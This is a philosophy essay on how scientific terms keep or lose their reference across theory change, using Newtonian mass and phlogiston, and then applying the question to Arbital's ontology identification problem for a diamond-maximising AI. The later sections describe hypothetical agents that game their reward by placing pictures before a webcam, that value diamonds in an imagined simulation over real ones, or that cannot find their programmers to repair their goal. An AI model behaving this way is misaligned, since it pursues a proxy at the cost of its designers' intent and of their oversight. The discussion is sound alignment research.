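Shapere (1998), in *Incommensurability*, takes both philosophers to mean that the two concepts of mass are too different to compare. But Kuhn repeatedly denied that incommensurable theories are incomparable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*. He later limited the idea to small groups of interdefined terms that have no exact translation. For example, followers of Ptolemy counted the Sun as a planet but not the Earth, while followers of Copernicus did the reverse. The two groups could still compare their predictions of where Mars would appear.

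The usual reply to Kuhn is that terms can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have different meanings, but both refer to Venus. Israel Scheffler used this distinction against Kuhn and Feyerabend, and Hilary Putnam explained how reference might survive a change of theory. On Putnam's account, people first attach a word to something by pointing to a sample or describing its effects. Later speakers use the word for the same thing, even if they come to believe something different about it. Newton could therefore have been wrong about mass and still referred to it.

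Raatikainen reports that many philosophers of science have criticised this approach. McDowell (2025) points out that Kuhn came to accept parts of it without giving up incommensurability.

Norton argues that a word's reference is stable when nothing else comes close to fitting what people use it to say. Jews, Christians and Muslims describe Jerusalem in conflicting ways but refer to the same city, because no other city fits most of what they say. Norton thinks "mass" is similar, since Newton's and Einstein's theories give the Moon the same mass to within a tiny error. But at the Moon's speed, rest mass and relativistic mass both fit. Norton's argument therefore gives good reason to think that Newton was talking about something in Einstein's physics, but not to prefer either rest mass or relativistic mass.

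### Quine's rabbits

The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a more general doubt, which he called the indeterminacy of translation. A linguist without an interpreter hears someone say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word could also mean "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life", since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Asking the speaker how many gavagai there are would not settle which, because the linguist could also change the translation of "one" and "same" to fit the answer. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still contradict each other, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

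This kind of indeterminacy need not affect an objective. Suppose a village allows no more than five gavagai in a garden. A linguist who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit part" instead of "rabbit" must also adjust the translation of the counting words, so the same gardens break the rule under either translation. The two readings of "mass", however, can lead to different decisions about the same body.

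### Field's partial denotation

Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) proposes that Newton's word "mass" partially denoted both relativistic mass and rest mass, and fully denoted neither. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a less sweeping claim than Quine's. Field's case depends on a particular mistake in Newton's physics, whereas Quine's doubt applies even to ordinary words such as "rabbit".

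Field also gives a way to judge what Newton said. Read "mass" as rest mass throughout a sentence, then as relativistic mass throughout. The sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither true nor false. The first four sentences in the table follow examples that Ryan (2002), in *Feyerabend and incommensurability*, takes from Field:

| Sentence in Newton's terms | As rest mass | As relativistic mass | Field's verdict |
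|---|---|---|---|
| The object on this balance has a mass between 1.21 and 1.22 kg | True | True | True |
| Of two bodies, the one with more mass needs more force for the same change of velocity | True | True | True |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Neither |
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed | True | False | Neither |
| The last two claims are both correct | False | False | False |

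The second sentence is true on both readings because the two bodies go through the same speeds. They have the same γ at each speed, so the body with more rest mass also has more relativistic mass. The last sentence joins two claims, and each reading makes a different one false. Field does not allow the reading to change halfway through a sentence, so the whole sentence is false, even though neither claim is false by itself.

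Field distinguishes partial denotation from ambiguity. A physicist today may use "mass" for rest mass on one occasion and relativistic mass on another, but each use refers to just one of them. Newton's "mass" partially denoted both quantities every time he used it.

Saying instead that Newton's word referred to nothing, as many philosophers say of "phlogiston", would make it hard to explain how people said anything true when they weighed an object and reported its mass. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field makes a similar point about an older term, "heavier than", which people used before Newton without distinguishing mass from weight. A 2 kg rock on the Moon has more mass than a 1 kg rock on Earth but only about a third of its weight. Field holds that there is no fact about which rock is heavier in the older sense. But if one rock has both more mass and more weight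 than another, it is definitely heavier.

David Papineau objects that Field also expects many current scientific terms to be indeterminate. If "rest mass" itself turns out to refer partly to each of several quantities, even the sentence about the balance might not be true on all of them. The most likely answer is that any later physics would still have to account for ordinary weighing, so its candidates for rest mass should agree to within 10 grams for an object on a kitchen balance. Claims with little margin for error are less secure. If an object weighs 1.00 kg, the claim that its mass is below 1.1 kg is more likely to hold after another revolution in physics than the claim that its mass is exactly constant.

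### The case for rest mass

John Earman and Arthur Fine replied to Field in 1977 that Newton's word had always referred to rest mass. According to Ryan, they denied only that "mass" had partially denoted two things, not that a term could do so. On their view, Newton was right that mass is constant and slightly wrong about momentum.

Rivadulla (2004), in *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, agrees with Earman and Fine because rest mass, like Newton's mass, is a property of the body alone. Observers moving at different speeds measure different values for a body's energy E and momentum p, but they all get the same value for √(E²/c² − p²)/c, which is its rest mass. For the body at 0.6c, E/c is 1.25 and p is 0.75, in the same units as before. Since 1.25² − 0.75² = 1, its rest mass is 1 kg. An observer moving with the body finds that E/c is 1 and p is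 0, and also gets 1 kg.

Most physicists now use "mass" to mean rest mass. Brown reports that the use of relativistic mass has declined, and Rivadulla quotes a 1948 letter in which Einstein recommends using only rest mass. Some physicists still disagree. Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass* defends the concept and argues that a well-known English translation makes Einstein's letter sound stricter than it was. Either way, modern usage is weak evidence of what Newton's word stood for, just as today's use of "fish" is weak evidence of what a law of 1818 covered.

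Newton's formula for momentum can even be exactly true of rest mass if "velocity" has a different meaning. Because a moving clock runs slow, dividing the distance a body covers in the laboratory by the time that passes on a clock it carries gives γv rather than v. For the body at 0.6c, γv is 0.75c, and multiplying by a rest mass of 1 kg gives the correct momentum of 0.75 kg·c. Both of Newton's claims about mass are then true. But Newton assumed that all clocks agree, so "velocity" now has two possible meanings. Delhôtel, in *Relativistic frameworks and the case for (or against) incommensurability*, argues that concentrating on mass cannot settle the dispute about incommensurability.

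### A limit of 1.1 kilograms

An engineer who knows only Newton's physics writes a rule to keep a body's mass below 1.1 kg. In Einstein's physics, "mass" in this rule could mean rest mass or relativistic mass. A body with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.02 kg at 0.2 of the speed of light, so it meets the rule on either reading. At 0.6 of the speed of light its relativistic mass is 1.25 kg, so it meets the rule only if "mass" means rest mass. The two readings start to give different results at about 0.42 of the speed of light, where γ reaches 1.1. The engineer's past decisions cannot settle which reading to use, because every body the engineer had dealt with was far slower than this.

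If Earman and Fine are right, the body stays within the limit at any speed. On Field's account, "its mass is below 1.1 kg" is true at 0.2c and neither true nor false at 0.6c. This suggests a cautious rule for following an objective whose terms have several readings, which is to act only where all the readings agree. Under this rule, the engineer may run the body at 0.2c but must never use a body with a rest mass of 1.2 kg, because it would exceed the limit on both readings at every speed.

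Field's account does not determine what to do at 0.6c. An operator who needs proof that a run complies with the rule will refuse a run at that speed, while one who needs proof of a violation before stopping a run will let it go ahead. Both can claim to act only where the readings agree. If the body is already moving at 0.6c, leaving it alone is as much a choice as slowing it down.

The same gap appears if the objective is to make the mass as small as possible:

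| Body | Speed | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6c | 1.00 kg | 1.25 kg |
| B | 0.2c | 1.10 kg | 1.12 kg |
| C | 0.2c | 0.80 kg | 0.82 kg |

C is better than A and B under both readings, but A has the smaller rest mass and B the smaller relativistic mass. An agent that acts only when the readings agree can choose C if it is available but cannot choose between A and B.

The method also depends on which readings are on the list. Relativistic mass differs between observers, and the engineer's rule does not specify an observer. A 1 kg body sitting on a bench has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg for someone flying past at 0.6c. If every possible observer's measurement counted as a reading, no body would definitely comply, because a fast enough observer would find its mass above 1.1 kg. Someone has to choose whose measurements count before the method can permit anything,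 and the laboratory's are the obvious choice.

### What the limit was for

Bishop and Stich (1998) describe a common strategy among philosophers of science, who make disputes depend on what a term refers to. An engineer who knows the reason for the limit often doesn't need to settle what the term refers to, just as the jurors in the whale-oil case could have asked what inspection was for.

If the limit was meant to control how much matter someone uses, rest mass is the better reading, and the body complies at 0.6c because moving it adds no atoms. But even rest mass is not an exact count of matter. McQueen explains in *Mass additivity and a priori entailment* that the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts in Newton's mechanics but not in special relativity. If two half-kilogram bodies fly in opposite directions at 0.6c inside a sealed box, the pair has a rest mass of 1.25 kg.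 According to Physics Today's *Whence the Force of F = ma*, relativity has no separate law that conserves mass, so the sum of the particles' rest masses can also change when they react. An inspector who cares about the amount of matter should count atoms.

If the limit was an energy budget, the answer depends on which energy it covered. A body's total energy is γmc², its relativistic mass times c², so a limit on total energy rules out 0.6c. But an engineer who knew only Newton's physics would more likely have meant the energy needed to bring the body up to speed. By Newton's formula, ½mv², a 1.1 kg body needs 0.198 units to reach 0.6c, where one unit is a kilogram times c². The 1 kg body actually needs (γ − 1)mc², or 0.25 units, which exceeds the limit. Newton's formula gives 0.25 units at that speed only for a body of 1.39 kg.

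The quantity that a load limit should restrict depends on the direction of the force. According to the formulas in Rivadulla's paper, a curved track that pushes the body sideways must exert a force of γma to give it an acceleration a, so relativistic mass, γm, is the right quantity to limit. But a buffer that stops the body head-on must exert a force of γ³ma to slow it at the same rate.

The table shows the mass that would make Newton's formula give the right answer for each purpose:

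| Purpose of the limit | At 0.2c | At 0.4c | At 0.6c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control the amount of matter | 1.00 kg | 1.00 kg | 1.00 kg |
| Protect a curved track | 1.02 kg | 1.09 kg | 1.25 kg |
| Limit the energy needed to reach this speed | 1.03 kg | 1.14 kg | 1.39 kg |
| Protect a buffer when the body first hits it | 1.06 kg | 1.30 kg | 1.95 kg |

At 0.4c, the body's rest mass is 1.00 kg and its relativistic mass is 1.09 kg, so both of Field's readings allow the run. But the run would exceed the energy budget and might break a buffer built for a 1.1 kg body. Neither mass is the quantity that matters for the buffer. An engineer who knows the limit is meant to protect the buffer can restate it as a maximum force in newtons, without the word "mass".

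## "Dephlogisticated air" and terms that may refer to nothing

Newton's "mass" has two good candidate referents in Einstein's physics, while "phlogiston", a central term of eighteenth-century chemistry, may have none, because modern chemists do not believe the substance exists. But chemists who believed in phlogiston also used the word in their names for gases they had in jars, such as "dephlogisticated air". Philosophers disagree about whether those names referred to anything, and their accounts give different results when someone has to carry out an order that uses the old terms.

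### Burning with and without phlogiston

The German chemist Georg Stahl taught that everything that burns contains phlogiston and releases it into the air. Burning wood loses its phlogiston and leaves ash, and heated metal loses it and leaves a powder called a calx. Charcoal, which is rich in phlogiston on this theory, can turn the calx back into metal. The theory also holds that a candle in a closed jar goes out because air can hold only a limited amount of phlogiston.

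In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley used a magnifying glass to focus sunlight on the red calx of mercury. The calx turned into mercury without any charcoal, and Priestley collected a gas. He eventually concluded that the calx had taken phlogiston from the air, leaving the air short of it. He thought such air could absorb more phlogiston than usual from a flame or an animal's breath, which explained why candles burned brightly and mice did well in it. Priestley called it dephlogisticated air.

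The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier proposed the reverse exchange, in which a burning substance takes oxygen from the air. In his theory, a calx is a metal combined with oxygen, and Priestley's gas was the oxygen that the calx of mercury releases when heated. The theory also explained why metals gain weight when they turn into calx. Even so, *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* (Chang, 2010) reports that well-informed commentators see no clear difference in how well the two theories initially fitted the evidence.

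The philosopher Philip Kitcher sets the two descriptions side by side in *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (1978), a paper reprinted in Balashov and Rosenberg's *Philosophy of Science* (2002):

| What the chemist does | Products in the phlogiston theory | Products in modern chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Heats a metal in air | Calx and phlogisticated air | Metal oxide and air poor in oxygen |
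| Heats the red calx of mercury | Mercury and dephlogisticated air | Mercury and oxygen |
| Pours acid on a metal | A salt and inflammable air | A salt and hydrogen |
| Passes steam over hot iron | Calx of iron and inflammable air | Iron oxide and hydrogen |

The table seems to match "dephlogisticated air" one to one with "oxygen". According to *Reference, Natural Kinds and Elements* (2018), chemists of the time often used "dephlogisticated air" interchangeably with rival names for oxygen, although "dephlogisticated" by itself had no translation in Lavoisier's chemistry. The whole name has a counterpart, but it literally describes air with the phlogiston removed, and no such gas has ever existed.

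### Descriptions and causes

On a description theory of reference, a word refers to whatever fits the description its users associate with it. Stahl defined phlogiston as the substance that burning things give off. No single substance comes out of everything that burns, so "phlogiston" refers to nothing. "Dephlogisticated air" contains that word, so it refers to nothing either.

It is hard to accept that "dephlogisticated air" refers to nothing, because Priestley seems to have said true things about the gas. After breathing some, he wrote that his "breast felt peculiarly light and easy". Henry Cavendish exploded inflammable air with dephlogisticated air and reported that they formed water. If these names referred to nothing, neither chemist managed to report what he had done.

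The problem is worse if each term in a theory gets its referent from its links to all the others. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that every term of a false theory would then fail to refer. If later chemists found a mistake in today's theory, "oxygen" would turn out to have referred to nothing too.

On a causal theory such as Putnam's, "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen, because Priestley first gave the name to a jar of oxygen, however badly he described it. But Cummiskey's *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* (1992) argues that purely causal theories cannot explain how a term could fail to refer. Sankey's *Translation Failure Between Theories* (1991) raises a similar objection, that a term for whatever causes some phenomenon would almost always refer to something. For example, if "phlogiston" refers to whatever causes burning, oxygen is an obvious candidate.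 "Dephlogisticated air" would then mean air without oxygen, and the mice that Priestley put in it would have died.

Frederick Kroon, another critic of the causal theory, proposed what Sedaghat Ahangari Hossein Zadeh (2014) calls the epistemic warrant theory of reference. On this theory, a word's referent depends on what the people who introduced the word had good grounds to believe. Priestley had excellent grounds to believe that his jar held an unusual gas, but much weaker grounds to believe that the gas had lost something.

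### Kitcher's rule for deciding between uses

Kitcher's solution is to look for the referent of each use of the name, rather than one referent for all of them. He traces each use of a word to an "initiating event", in which someone either encountered a thing or picked it out by a description. A word's "reference potential" is the set of events that normally initiate a community's uses of it. For "dephlogisticated air", these events came to include both Stahl's definition of phlogiston and chemists' encounters with the gas from the calx of mercury.

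To find what a particular use of a term refers to, Kitcher looks for the event that best explains why the speaker used it. He assumes that the speaker's beliefs and desires relate to each other and to the world much as ours do, an assumption the philosopher Richard Grandy named the principle of humanity. Priestley was reasoning from the definition of "dephlogisticated air" when he inferred that heating the calx must leave it behind, so the term referred to nothing in that case. It referred to oxygen when he described how it felt to breathe the gas, because he was reporting an effect of oxygen.

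Chemists also used "phlogiston" in different ways. Priestley and the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan believed for a time that inflammable air was phlogiston, and they recorded the properties of hydrogen under the name "phlogiston". On Kitcher's account, these uses referred to hydrogen, though Stahl's had referred to nothing.

Kitcher compares this with an invented millionaire, Eustacia Evergreen, who hires an impostor to take over her public life. A neighbour who says that Eustacia has invited him skiing is talking about the impostor. Another neighbour, who promises to introduce a guest to the famous Eustacia, is talking about the millionaire and cannot keep the promise. Neither notices the difference, because both think there is only one woman. The phlogiston chemists likewise thought that the gas from the calx fitted the description.

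This differs from partial denotation, which gives each of Newton's uses of "mass" the same two candidate referents. Kitcher accepts, however, that the evidence will sometimes not show which referent a speaker had in mind. An interpreter can then only list the possibilities.

In *Kitcher on Reference* (1997), Stathis Psillos doubts that Kitcher's theory works for abandoned terms like Priestley's. One difficulty is that Priestley never stopped believing the definition. If someone had asked him what he was breathing, he would have said air without phlogiston. The sorting of his uses may therefore reflect what modern readers know about oxygen more than what Priestley had in mind. One could ask what he would have said after learning that phlogiston did not exist, but his answer might be a new decision about the word rather than a report of what he had meant.

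Encountering a gas also does not determine what someone has named. The contents of Priestley's jar were oxygen, but they were also a gas, a product of mercury calx and a mixture with some impurities. Stanford and Kitcher (2000), in *Refining the Causal Theory of Reference for Natural Kind Terms*, respond by putting some description back into the theory. They associate a word with a range of samples, a range of foils (things to which it does not apply) and a set of properties. The word refers to the inner structure that helps cause those properties in the samples and that the foils lack. For "dephlogisticated air", the samples could be jars of Priestley's gas, the foils could be jars of inflammable air, and the properties could be that flames burn and mice live in the gas. Oxygen meets these conditions. For "phlogiston", the samples would be things that burn, and if no single ingredient explains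 why they all burn, the word refers to nothing.

### Lewis's definition by role

The philosopher David Lewis defined theoretical terms by the roles they play in a theory. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), he imagines a detective who explains a crime as the work of three unknown people, X, Y and Z. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other three people, then X was Plum, Y was Peacock and Z was Mustard.

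Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) makes the method exact. Write the theory as one long sentence, T[t₁, …, tₙ], where the t's are its new terms, and keep the ordinary meanings of all the older words. Replace each new term with a variable to get T[x₁, …, xₙ]. The claim that something fills the roles is then

∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T[x₁, …, xₙ].

Logicians call this the theory's Ramsey sentence. If exactly one set of things makes T[x₁, …, xₙ] true, each term names the thing in its place. If no set does, or if several do, Lewis holds that the terms name nothing.

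A short version of the phlogiston theory, with x for "phlogiston" and y for "dephlogisticated air", might have five clauses:

1. Burning things give off x.
2. A calx that absorbs x becomes a metal.
3. Air that loses its x becomes y.
4. Heating the red calx of mercury produces y.
5. Mice live longer in a jar of y than in a jar of ordinary air.

Oxygen fits y in clauses 4 and 5, but nothing fits x in clause 1, so no pair satisfies all five clauses. Because Lewis fills the roles together, "dephlogisticated air" refers to nothing, just like "phlogiston".

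Lewis saw that this was too strict, since almost every theory contains some mistake. He suggests the terms could name whatever comes nearest to fitting, "if it comes near enough", and he still writes "or near enough" in *Naming the Colours*. He thinks the phlogiston theory comes nowhere near, but he gives no measure of nearness. Counting the clauses satisfied would be a poor measure. Air without its nitrogen is about 95 per cent oxygen, so nitrogen as x and oxygen as y satisfy clauses 3, 4 and 5 fairly well. If three of the five clauses were enough, phlogiston would be nitrogen, even though nitrogen does not burn.

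The count gives the wrong answer because clause 1 matters more than the others to what "phlogiston" meant. Papineau (1996) asks which of a theory's assumptions help to define its terms, and any answer also affects what counts as a near fit. "Dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen if clauses 4 and 5 alone define it, but to nothing if clause 3 is also required. The theory does not specify which clauses are definitions, so interpreters have to choose. Lewowicz (2011), in *The term phlogiston and the notion of "failure to refer"*, goes further and holds that people negotiate both reference and failure to refer.

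Lewis also leaves open which version of a theory should define its terms. If it is always the current one, the meaning of "electron" shifts whenever physicists revise their theory. If it is the original, a historian may know more about what "electron" means than a working physicist.

### Candidates for phlogiston

Kim (2008), in *The 'Instrumental' Reality of Phlogiston*, argues that phlogiston was as real to French chemists as any other chemical substance, partly because they could obtain it in the laboratory.

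Hydrogen has the best historical claim to being what "phlogiston" referred to. Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, finds that several prominent phlogiston theorists identified phlogiston with hydrogen, and that this view was fairly well entrenched by the early nineteenth century. He concludes that chemists were rational to drop phlogiston but would also have been rational to keep it. But hydrogen does not fill every role Stahl gave phlogiston, since a burning metal does not give off hydrogen.

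Electrons are a better match for phlogiston in the case of metals. When a metal burns, its atoms lose electrons to oxygen, so something does leave the metal. *Lost in Innovation*, a post on LessWrong, adds that free electrons explain the properties that metals share, as phlogiston was meant to do. It cites the chemist Gilbert Lewis, who made a similar comparison in 1926.

*Polemic History Phlogiston Theory Electron Transfer Voltage* objects that the amount of phlogiston in a reaction should depend on the voltage as well as on the number of electrons. By its formula, a reaction that transfers one electron at 2 volts involves twice as much phlogiston as one at 1 volt. Charge times voltage is energy, so on this proposal phlogiston looks more like chemical energy than like a particle.

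Hricko's *How and How Not to Be Whiggish About 'Phlogiston'* (2016) accepts that "phlogiston" sometimes referred to hydrogen but rejects the claim that it referred to electrons as an anachronism. In his view, a theoretical term refers to something through the operations scientists use to identify it. Chemists in the 1780s could pour acid on iron and collect hydrogen, but they had no operation for picking out electrons. That is a good reason not to credit them with talking about electrons, but a weaker reason against replacing "phlogiston" with "electrons" today, because a replacement need not match what the old speakers meant.

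### Two orders in the old language

Suppose a chemist from 1785 tells an assistant with modern training to fill a jar with "dephlogisticated air." On the causal theory, the assistant should supply oxygen. On Kitcher's account, the right response depends on what prompted the order. If the chemist has just watched a mouse revive in Priestley's gas and wants more of it, the phrase refers to oxygen. If the chemist has been reasoning from Stahl's definition and wants to see what air is like without phlogiston, the phrase refers to nothing. On Lewis's method, it refers to oxygen only if the assistant treats the gas's role as separate from phlogiston's.

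Under the description theory, the order is impossible to carry out if "dephlogisticated air" means air that has lost its phlogiston. But an assistant could also take it to mean air that contains no phlogiston. Since phlogiston doesn't exist, all air qualifies, and the assistant could return the jar untouched. A mouse sealed inside would then die sooner than the chemist expected.

The chemist then says, "Remove all phlogiston from the room." The assistant's action depends on what they take the order to mean:

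| Reading of the order | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| "Phlogiston" is empty, and so is the order | Reports that there is nothing to carry out |
| "Phlogiston" is empty, so the room already has none | Reports success and does nothing |
| Phlogiston is whatever causes burning | Removes the oxygen |
| Phlogiston is hydrogen gas, as Kirwan thought | Tests the air and removes the trace of hydrogen |
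| Phlogiston is electrons | Cannot comply while leaving a room |
| The chemist wants air that is good to breathe | Opens a window |
| The chemist wants to prevent a fire | Takes out the wood and lamp oil |

Whether the order to remove phlogiston from the room is empty or already satisfied depends partly on a convention in logic. Lewis prefers a system in which "Phlogiston is in the room" can be false, so an order to make it false is already satisfied. On a view he attributes to Frege and Strawson, the sentence has no truth value, so the order is neither satisfied nor unsatisfied. A third convention makes every empty name refer to one arbitrarily chosen object. If that object were the clock on the wall, removing the clock would satisfy the order.

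The same choice affects an agent with a numerical objective. Suppose it loses one point for each gram of phlogiston in the room and one for each pound its work costs. If the amount of phlogiston is zero whatever the agent does, only the cost affects its score, so it does nothing. If the amount is undefined, so is every score, and the agent cannot even prefer a cheap plan to an expensive one.

Neither result helps a chemist who is coughing in a smoky room. The assistant has to replace the order, a step that some AI researchers call "rescuing the utility function", and the replacement depends on why the chemist gave the order. Pumping in oxygen would make the air better to breathe but also make any fire burn faster. An eighteenth-century chemist could have wanted both fresh air and protection from fire without seeing a conflict, because according to phlogiston theory, removing phlogiston would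 help with both.

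## A goal of making diamonds, given to a machine that revises its physics

A chemist who gives up phlogiston can still explain what the old orders that mentioned it were for, but a machine that revises its physics while pursuing a written objective may have nobody to ask what the objective was for. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online reference work started by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is about a machine whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond.

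Diamond is a useful test because it has an unusually exact definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds (bonds in which atoms share electrons) to four other carbon atoms. The designers don't have to explain happiness or justice to the machine. The article also assumes that the machine has unlimited computing power, so it can't fail for lack of speed. If designers can't write down even this goal, they probably can't write down a more complicated one.

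Arbital separates two difficulties. The first, "unknown substrate", is that the designers do not know what diamond is ultimately made of. Carbon nuclei contain protons and protons contain quarks, but something else may underlie quarks. The second, "unknown representation", is that the designers know exactly what diamond is but cannot tell which part of the machine's learned model stands for it. This second difficulty can arise without any new physics, such as when the machine finds a more efficient way to store what it already knows. Arbital therefore expects real designers to meet it long before a machine discovers new laws of nature.

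### Looking for diamonds inside a program

Arbital's first attempt uses AIXI-tl, a version of Hutter's ideal agent that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. Each program predicts the agent's sensor readings and rewards from its actions. To make the agent pursue diamonds instead of rewards, a designer would have to read the amount of diamond off whichever programs predict best.

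The designer knows that a program's output should match the bits arriving from a webcam, but the steps that produce this output are unlabelled. Even if the program contains a model of every atom, the designer has no general rule for finding the carbon in it. In Arbital's most extreme example, a program simulates a universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves, then induces that civilisation to predict the webcam's bits. To count diamonds, the designer would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, decode its thoughts and hope that it had already counted the diamonds outside the simulation.

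The designer could reward the agent for seeing pictures of diamonds, but the agent would then have reason to put pictures in front of the webcam, as with the delusion box.

### Carbon atoms as basic objects

In the next attempt, the designers fix the representation in advance. They know the physics of about 1900, which has atoms but no nuclei, and they allow the machine only models made entirely of atoms. Each atom has a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms. Arbital calls this machine AIXI-atomic and assumes that it knows how simulated light produces its webcam's readings.

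The machine then sees the results of experiments on nuclei and quantum effects. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus of six protons with electrons around it. AIXI-atomic cannot, because none of its hypotheses contain protons. It has to find a universe of indivisible atoms that would produce the same results, and the simplest one contains an enormous computer, built from such atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam.

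AIXI-atomic would therefore try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. It would place no value on the diamonds in our world, since it models them as part of a simulation. According to Arbital, it is not obvious how such a machine would behave.

Letting the machine consider quantum physics would not help if the utility function still counted only type-6 atoms, because every quantum universe would score zero whatever the machine did. Suppose it gives quantum physics a probability of 0.999999 and the giant computer one in a million. Covering the Earth in real diamonds then has an expected score of zero. The machine would prefer a plan that destroys all real diamonds but would make ten diamonds outside the giant computer if that computer exists, because that plan has an expected score of 0.00001.

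Designers today could write the goal in terms of quantum fields. But physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and a deeper theory could cause the same failure again.

### Six protons and a varying number of neutrons

AIXI-atomic lacks the step that Arbital calls utility rebinding, in which "carbon atom" in the utility function becomes "nucleus with six protons". Arbital's article gives no formula for this step. De Blanc's map is a formula of this kind, but it is practical only for very small models.

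A rebinding rule might be easier to write for a machine that describes the world at several levels. An engineer thinks about wings when calculating lift and about atoms when choosing an alloy. If the goal referred to diamond at the upper level, as a hard, sparkling material, a change in the theory of atoms might leave the goal intact. Arbital reports that nobody had worked out how to do probability theory with such layered models, even assuming unlimited computing power.

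Even a correct rebinding leaves open whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 have eight. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds, so it can form diamond, though a heavier one. The old objective does not settle the question, because it was stated in a physics whose atoms had no neutrons. Carbon-14 is also radioactive, and half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. That is a drawback if the designers wanted diamonds that last, which their definition does not specify.

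Arbital compares carbon-14 to chimpanzees. Someone who has met only human beings and inanimate objects can value "people" without difficulty. Once they learn that chimpanzees have some parts of a human mind but not others, they must decide how much chimpanzees matter. Learning more neuroscience would not settle this. Arbital suggests treating such edge cases as a separate problem and first working out how to rebind "carbon" if every carbon nucleus had six neutrons.

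The machine could ask its programmers about the edge cases, but to do that it needs a definition of "programmer". If it defines programmers as made of carbon atoms and now finds only quantum fields, it may be unable to locate them, and so unable to get their help in repairing its goal.

A commenter on the article objects that whatever process first taught the machine to recognise programmers from its perceptions could do so again under the new physics. The commenter thinks the whole difficulty may be an artefact of the diamond example, which is so simple that designers are tempted to write a model of the world by hand. This is a good objection to AIXI-atomic but a weaker one to unknown representation, because designers who let a machine learn the concept of diamond still have to find that concept and check that it is right.

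### Describing what to look for

Arbital suggests restricting the machine to models that people can read, such as networks of causes and effects. A designer could then write a description of carbon and search the model for anything that fits it, repeating the search after every revision. The article's example is a thing made of six parts of one kind near six of a second kind and six of a third, bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron. This description rejects carbon-14, which has eight neutrons, so a designer who used it would have excluded that isotope without noticing.

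Hibbard gives a small example of a goal stated as a description. A machine has two sensor readings, each on or off, that follow a seven-step cycle, with a 1 per cent chance of a disturbance at each step. Two such readings have only four combinations, too few to distinguish the seven steps, so the machine infers a third variable that it cannot see. It earns 1 point whenever it correctly reports the variable that its readings do not show. The designer wrote this description of the variable before the machine had learned any model, and it fits exactly one variable in the learned model.

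A description might also fit several variables, or stop fitting any after the machine revises its model, even if the machine's predictions stay the same. In Hibbard's example, the hidden variable always equals the value that the state behind the first reading had one step earlier. A machine whose rules could refer directly to the past would not need this variable. Apart from the disturbances, the first reading is on exactly when its values two and three steps earlier differed, and the second reading repeats the first after two steps. A machine that adopted these rules would predict both readings as well as before, but the designer's description would no longer fit anything in its model.

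Designers could instead show the machine labelled pictures and define diamond as whatever causes them. But the causes of a picture include the light that reached the camera and the pressure that formed the stone, as well as the stone itself. If several candidates fit, Arbital recommends that the machine ask the programmers rather than pursue a weighted mixture of the candidates.

### Rescuing a goal

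People can react to physics much as AIXI-atomic does. Someone who learns that people are made of atoms may feel that love and friendship are not real. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends a different default, which is to value Y as you valued X if X turns out to be made of Y.

The article imagines people who value a warm world for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that heat does not exist, but their bathwater is as warm as before. If they follow the default, they will still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter.

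Arbital presents this as advice, not as a discovery about heat. An agent that stops valuing heat and one that values the motion of particles are both consistent, and neither has a reason to adopt the other's values. The argument can only persuade someone who is still undecided and would rather not have a utility function that is zero everywhere.

*What's a good ontology?* (2015) is less optimistic, arguing that changing your ontology generally changes your values. For example, someone who does not know that other planets exist cannot want to explore them. This is compatible with the rescue of heat, because an agent can keep all its old preferences and still have to form new ones about things it had never considered.

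A rescue is harder when one concept splits into two. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and of fireplaces as one thing, the default would give both new concepts the old value. But people might reasonably stop caring about one of them after learning how different the two are.

The default does not apply when the key term refers to nothing, because there is no Y for X to consist of. Scientists once thought heat was a fluid called caloric. Suppose someone had come to believe that caloric was what made a warm room good. After learning that there is no such fluid, they could give up on warmth or look for the nearest thing to caloric, which Arbital suggests might be electricity. But electricity would do little to warm the room unless it ran a heater. Arbital prefers to "rewind and rescue", which means dropping the theory of caloric and returning to the liking for warmth that came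 before it.

A machine whose utility function is just "maximise caloric" has no earlier liking for warmth to return to, so its designers would have to supply the reason for the goal. The designers partly do this in an example from Rao Pärnpuu's thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*. Medieval designers who think witches cause disease build a machine to eradicate witches, and measure its success by the level of disease. The machine eventually finds that killing supposed witches has no effect on disease. Pärnpuu doubts that anything connects the category of witches to that of bacteria, which makes an ordinary translation very hard. But because the machine is scored on the level of disease, it has a reason to abandon witches and look for other causes, which it would lack if it were scored on the number of witches killed.

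It can also be unclear how far to rewind. Arbital points out that Christian beliefs about souls helped inspire opposition to slavery. Someone who stopped believing in souls and discarded every conviction that grew out of that belief might also discard equal rights.

### Several problems under one name

The kinds of change that Pärnpuu distinguishes require different knowledge from the translator:

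| Change | Example | What the translator needs |
|---|---|---|
| A category reduces to a more detailed one | Heat becomes the motion of molecules | A law that links the two |
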